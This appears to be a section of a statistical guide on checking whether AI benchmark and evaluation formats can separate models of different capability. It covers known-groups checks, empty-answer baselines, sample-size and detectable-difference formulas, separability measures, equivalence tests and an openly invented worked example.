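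The known difference should also be about as small as the differences evaluators care about. Two successive versions of a model make a better test than a leading model and a tiny one, which almost any format can separate. If the new model is stronger than every known one, evaluators can compare it with a handicapped copy of itself, such as one with less time to reason or without a tool that the tasks require. They should confirm on other tasks that the handicap lowers performance.

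If a check finds no gap between a weak model and a strong one, it may have used too few items. Evaluators should work out beforehand how many they need to detect the expected gap, and use several pairs of models in case one pair is unusual.

Testing a format on two models believed to differ in strength is partly circular, because that belief usually rests on other evaluations. If those evaluations were wrong and the models are equal, a good format will fail the test. A bad format will pass if it rewards long answers and the other evaluations do too.

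One remedy is to compare different sizes of the same model, as Hu and colleagues did. Qian and colleagues also compared sizes within families, because differences in training make comparisons between families less certain. But size is an imperfect guide to strength. On GPQA, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 49.5 percent and the 235-billion-parameter one scored 47.5 percent. Hu and colleagues suspect that memorized questions or an uneven mix of difficulty cause such reversals. Chance could also explain this one, since the scores differ by only four correct answers out of 198. The larger model also uses only 22 billion of its parameters at a time.

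Evaluators can also leave the benchmark they are testing out of the evidence. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for 158 benchmarks and 117 models in *Benchmark Health Index*. To assess each benchmark, they calculated a model's strength from how often it beat others on the remaining benchmarks. This keeps a benchmark's own results from counting in its favor, but it doesn't help if the remaining benchmarks share its flaws. Evidence of a different kind is more convincing. For a format based on votes, evaluators could test it with models that differ on tasks with checkable answers, or with a model they have handicapped in a way whose effect they understand.

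### Identical models and empty answers

Entering one model under two names shows how large a gap can arise between identical models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports submitting two identical copies of a model to Arena and finding four other models ranked between them. Chance easily explains that gap, but anyone relying on the exact ranks would have thought the two copies differed.

Comparing two copies of the same model once can reveal a large bias but not a small one. To check the margins of error, evaluators can repeat the comparison many times. About 5 percent of the repetitions should show a statistically significant difference at the usual threshold. A much higher share means that the margins are too narrow or that something other than the model affects the scores.

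An empty-answer baseline measures how much credit a format gives to empty answers. τ-bench tests AI agents on handling customer requests, and some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent returning only empty responses passed 38 percent of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. The paper also recommends the opposite control, a program that solves every task correctly. If that program fails a task, the task or its scoring is faulty.

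Testing a simple script that contains no AI model also helps. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service, remove duplicates and submit the result. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, both averaged 97.5 points, and a script without a language model scored 96.8. A submission with a tidy report but no records received about 65 percent of the points, and invented records scored the same as correct ones.

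The benchmark had two faults. The software around the model made nearly all the important decisions, such as when to try again after an error, and the scoring checked the form of the submission instead of the records in it. The researchers tested each fix separately on seven models. Correcting only the scoring left all seven tied, because the software still made most of the decisions. Letting the models make those decisions without correcting the scoring didn't separate them properly either. With both fixes, the average scores of eight models ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 7B. The zeros are a floor effect, and the researchers note that the weakest models may have failed at copying out the records rather than at handling errors.

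A high baseline also makes raw scores hard to interpret. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) therefore rescales its scores so that uninformative answers, such as an empty string or a random label, count as zero. If empty answers earn 38 percent, a model that scores 69 percent gets a rescaled score of 0.5. The correction for guessing rescales scores in the same way. Both methods make scores easier to read but don't improve discriminating power.

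### From pilot to smallest detectable difference

A pilot should give both models the same items, and each item more than once, so that evaluators can measure prediction noise (variation in a model's answers to the same item) separately from data noise (variation due to the choice of items). Repeating the whole test a few times and measuring how much the total score varies misses data noise and estimates prediction noise less precisely. In an example from Wang with 100 questions and five runs, measuring the variation question by question made the typical error of the noise estimate about 22 times smaller.

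For right-or-wrong items, the variance of the item-by-item difference is

v = d − g²

where d is the share of items on which the two models' results differ and g is the gap between their scores. With N items, the smallest difference that a study can detect with 90 percent power is

smallest detectable difference = 3.24 × √(v/N)

Before running a pilot, evaluators can estimate v using Wang's rule of thumb that it is often close to p(1 − p) for two models with success rates near p. Two models that score about 60 percent on 500 shared questions would need a gap of about 7 points for the test to distinguish them.

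A pilot measures small gaps poorly, so evaluators should calculate the size of the full study from the smallest difference that matters to them, not from the gap they saw in the pilot.

Software can also give the wrong number of questions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example in which a comparison needs 1,028 shared questions. Three of five common formulas and calculators lead to 515 if the user applies a standard adjustment for shared questions to their output, which covers only one model's share of the noise.

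Item analysis, described earlier, can then show why a format separates models poorly. Hu and colleagues classed only 20 percent of GPQA questions and 35 percent of GSM8K questions as informative for the Qwen3 family, because most of the others were too easy or too hard. Unusual patterns in the results are also worth checking. A seemingly easy task that agents always fail may be impossible, and agents that succeed only on the hardest tasks may have found a shortcut.

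Split-half agreement tests whether another selection of items would give similar results. Evaluators divide the items randomly into two halves, score every model on each half and correlate the two sets of scores. Because each half is shorter than the full test, they correct the correlation r with the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability of the full test = 2r / (1 + r)

A correlation of 0.8 between the two halves of a test gives a reliability of 0.89 for the full test. Questions about the same passage should stay in the same half, since separating them makes the halves agree more than two independent tests would. Like other measures of reliability, this estimate is higher when the models vary widely in strength.

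Qian and colleagues used a related measure, the average agreement between model rankings from repeated random samples of a benchmark's items. For complete benchmarks, Kendall's τ averaged 0.59, which means two samples put about 80 percent of model pairs in the same order.

### Measures for a whole format

Several groups have proposed a single number for how well a benchmark separates models. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) use separability, the share of model pairs whose 95 percent confidence intervals don't overlap. They tested 20 models on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard and found that the intervals didn't overlap for 87.4 percent of the 190 pairs, compared with 22.6 percent on MT-Bench. Yet both benchmarks ranked the models much as people's votes did, with correlations of 0.93 for Arena-Hard and 0.90 for MT-Bench. A benchmark can therefore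 have a high rank correlation with people's votes even if it can't confidently separate most pairs of models.

Separability is stricter than the usual significance test. Two independent confidence intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the gap between their estimates exceeds about 2.8 standard errors of that gap, whereas the usual test requires 1.96.

Kotawala's resolution ratio applies almost the same threshold to models that answer the same questions:

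q = N / N*

Let q be the number of questions in a benchmark divided by the number needed to detect a gap of the observed size with 80 percent power. The benchmark is large enough if q is at least 1. In 40 comparisons of small models on four benchmarks, q was below 1 in 11, including all those with gaps of 2 points or less and none with gaps above 5 points. On HellaSwag, a gap of 0.46 points was just significant by one test (p = 0.049), but q was only about 0.5, which is typical of a barely significant result.

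Kotawala also compared each of the top ten models on MMLU-Pro with the next one down. The benchmark's 12,032 questions were too few to distinguish the models in four of the nine pairs, or in six pairs after allowing for the grouping of questions by subject. The fourth- and fifth-ranked models were 6.6 points apart, a gap that takes 432 questions to detect if the questions are independent. But a few subjects produced much of that gap, so allowing for the grouping raised the requirement to 13,621. This adjustment matters if evaluators want to generalize to other subjects, and its result depends on how they group the questions. With other groupings, the benchmark had too few questions for between five and nine of the pairs.

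The discriminability score in Benchmark² combines the relative spread of models' scores with the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than two points. Qian and colleagues consider a score above 0.4 good and one below 0.2 poor. Omni-MATH and OlympiadBench, two sets of competition mathematics problems, scored highest, at 0.79 and 0.76. Four of the 15 benchmarks scored below 0.2.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues also count pairs, but their threshold is 2 percent of the range between the best and worst scores. HumanEval gets a perfect result, with all pairs counted as separate. However, only four models had reported scores on it, and the threshold is less than one of its 164 problems, so any two different scores counted as a real difference.

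Heineman and colleagues' signal-to-noise ratio accounts for noise late in training. Among models with 1 billion parameters, the ratio was 27.9 for the quiz benchmark TriviaQA and 1.2 for GSM8K, which was too hard for models of that size. GSM8K is now too easy for the best models, so its ratio among small models does not show how well it separates the best ones.

Heineman and colleagues also show that a different score can make an overly hard test useful. They measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the correct answer, instead of whether it produced that answer. On a set of mathematics problems, the ratio rose from 1.9 to 88.6. The share of pairs that came out in the same order for small models as for larger ones rose from 51 to 90 percent. This method works only if evaluators can see a model's probabilities.

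| Measure | Best use | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Separability | Checking how many pairs a benchmark can confidently separate | Easily inflated by including very different models |
| Resolution ratio | Checking whether a benchmark is large enough for a particular gap | Uncertain when the observed gap is close to zero |
| Discriminability score | Screening many benchmarks when only total scores are available | Leaves out the number of questions |
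| Signal-to-noise ratio | Choosing benchmarks for use during training | Leaves out noise from the choice of questions |

The resolution ratio, together with a known-groups check, is the most useful of these measures for deciding between two particular models. The others average over a pool of models, so they can be high even when the format cannot separate the two best models at all.

### The danger of selecting for separation

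Keeping only the items that separate models best can reward an irrelevant quality. When Li, Chiang and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to answer in more detail, its Arena-Hard score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. After they adjusted for style, the same instruction lowered its score from 41.7 to 39.8. Separability was almost the same with the adjustment (86.8 percent) as without it (87.4 percent), so measuring it would not have revealed that style was affecting the scores.

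In one test, 250 randomly chosen prompts from real conversations separated 75.6 percent of model pairs, but the resulting ranking had a correlation of only 0.46 with people's preferences. A similar set of carefully chosen prompts separated 86.7 percent of pairs, with a correlation of 0.92.

Selecting subjects by signal-to-noise ratio can also narrow what a test covers. Heineman and colleagues found that the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios predicted the ranking of larger models better than all 57 did, by 2.6 percentage points. The smaller set may work well for choosing training data, but it leaves out 41 subjects that matter to a claim about broad knowledge. Low ratios also weren't a reliable sign of bad questions. Of the 20 subjects with the most errors, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios, but about seven would be there by chance.

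Items that separate one group of models may separate another group less well. Qian and colleagues kept the 35 percent of items that best separated models and on which larger models rarely scored below smaller ones. For two models of 32 and 7 billion parameters that were used to select the items, the gap in scores grew from 15.3 to 35.2 points. For two models of the same sizes that weren't used, it grew from 16.6 to 27.9. Much of the improvement therefore carried over to other models, but measuring it on the models used for selection overstated it. When they selected items only for separation, rankings became less stable than on the full benchmark.

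Evaluators can limit these risks by deciding beforehand how many items each topic should have and selecting only within topics. They should also measure the improvement on models not used in the selection, and check that answer length and formatting don't explain it.

### When a null result means "the same"

A resolution ratio below 1 doesn't show that two models are equal, as Kotawala stresses, and neither does a difference that isn't significant. To claim equality, evaluators need an equivalence test. They first choose a margin M, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. They then calculate a 90 percent confidence interval for the difference:

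observed difference ± 1.645 × standard error

If the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the difference in the models' scores lies between −M and M, evaluators can call the models equivalent within that margin. This amounts to two tests, one of whether the new model is better by at least M and one of whether it is worse by at least M. The interval is 90 percent because each test has a 5 percent risk of error. If the models are equal, a study needs about 10.8 × v/M² shared items to have a 90 percent chance of showing equivalence, where v is the variance of the per-item score differences. It needs nearly the same number to detect a gap of M.

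An insensitive format easily passes an equivalence test because it gives similar scores to models that differ in capability. Evaluators should therefore use the known-groups check to work out how many points a meaningful difference in capability produces, and set the equivalence margin accordingly. For example, if two successive versions of a model score 12 points apart and a capability difference half that size would matter, the margin should be at most 6 points.

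The following rule then gives a verdict:

| Known-groups check near this level | Result for the two models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Failed or not done | No significant difference | No conclusion about capability; repair or test the format |
| Passed | Interval extends beyond the margin, no significant difference | Undecided; collect more items |
| Passed | Interval lies within the margin | Equivalent for this purpose, even if a tiny difference is significant |
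| Passed | Significant difference, interval extends beyond the margin | Different, though perhaps by less than the margin |

If the main concern is that a new model might be more dangerous, only the upper end of the interval matters. Evaluators then need to show that any increase is smaller than M, but they don't have to rule out a decrease.

### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model, N, is better than its current model, S, at finding errors in data analyses. The company also has its previous model, W. On 600 statistics problems with checkable answers, S solved 71 percent and W 55 percent, so the company treats S and W as its known groups. All the numbers in this example are invented.

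Its first format is a chat comparison. Members of the public read two replies to each of 200 ordinary questions about data and vote for the better one. S beats W by 106 votes to 94, or 53 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 46 to 60 percent. The study had enough votes to reliably detect a win rate of about 61 percent or higher. When the company enters S under two names, the votes split 103 to 97, so there is no sign of bias. But a fixed, polite reply with no useful content wins 68 of 200 votes against S, which suggests many voters can't recognize a good answer.

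To find the cause, the company asks a statistician to compare S's and W's replies to 100 of the questions without knowing which model wrote them. The statistician finds the replies equally good on 75 questions. On the other 25, the statistician prefers S 20 times, and the public voters agree with the statistician on 16 of the 25. If voters choose at random when the replies are equally good, S should win about 52 percent of votes overall. By the rule for counting votes, detecting that lead would take about 6,000 votes. Using only questions on which the replies differ in quality would reduce the number to about 370, and using only judges who always agree with the statistician would reduce it to about 470. Doing both would reduce it to about 29.

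The company therefore prepares 100 real analyses, each with one serious error and an answer key. The model has up to six exchanges with a simulated user who provides details only when asked. A grader with the answer key records whether the model found the error.

| Result on the 100 analyses | Number |
|---|---|
| Both S and W find the error | 40 |
| Only S finds it | 24 |
| Only W finds it | 6 |
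| Neither finds it | 30 |

S now leads by 64 to 46 percent. The models' results differ on 30 percent of the analyses, so v is 0.30 − 0.18², or 0.27, and the standard error is 5.2 points. The 18-point lead is about 3.5 standard errors, so the format passes the known-groups check. When the analyses are split randomly in half, S leads by 20 points on one half and 16 on the other. S finds 62 errors on a second run, and the fixed reply finds none.

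Statisticians then review all 100 answer keys without seeing the models' results, and replace four faulty analyses. If they had reviewed only the six on which W beat S, they would have removed faulty evidence against S but left equally faulty evidence in its favor.

The company decides that an improvement of 9 points would matter, which is half the difference between W and S in the pilot. Detecting that takes about 350 analyses. The company prepares 400 new ones, which lowers the smallest detectable difference to about 8.4 points. It tests all three models on the new set so that the main study includes its own known-groups check.

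W finds 47 percent of the errors, S finds 63 percent and N finds 64 percent. The gap between S and W is 16 points (95 percent interval 10.9 to 21.1), so the format still separates them. The gap between N and S is 1 point (90 percent interval −3.2 to 5.2). N succeeds on 54 analyses where S fails, and S succeeds on 50 where N fails.

That interval lies well within the margin of 9 points. Even if the true step from W to S were only 10.9 points, half of it would be 5.4, which is still above the upper end of the interval. The company can conclude that N and S are equivalent, to within half a step, at finding errors in analyses like these. It can't rule out an improvement of 4 or 5 points, and it has learned nothing about other skills.

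An equivalence test on the original chat format could have produced a similar verdict for models that differ. If S won 52.1 percent of 1,500 votes against W, the 90 percent interval would run from 50.0 to 54.2 percent. If the company had chosen a margin of 45 to 55 percent without a known-groups check, it would have declared W and S equivalent.
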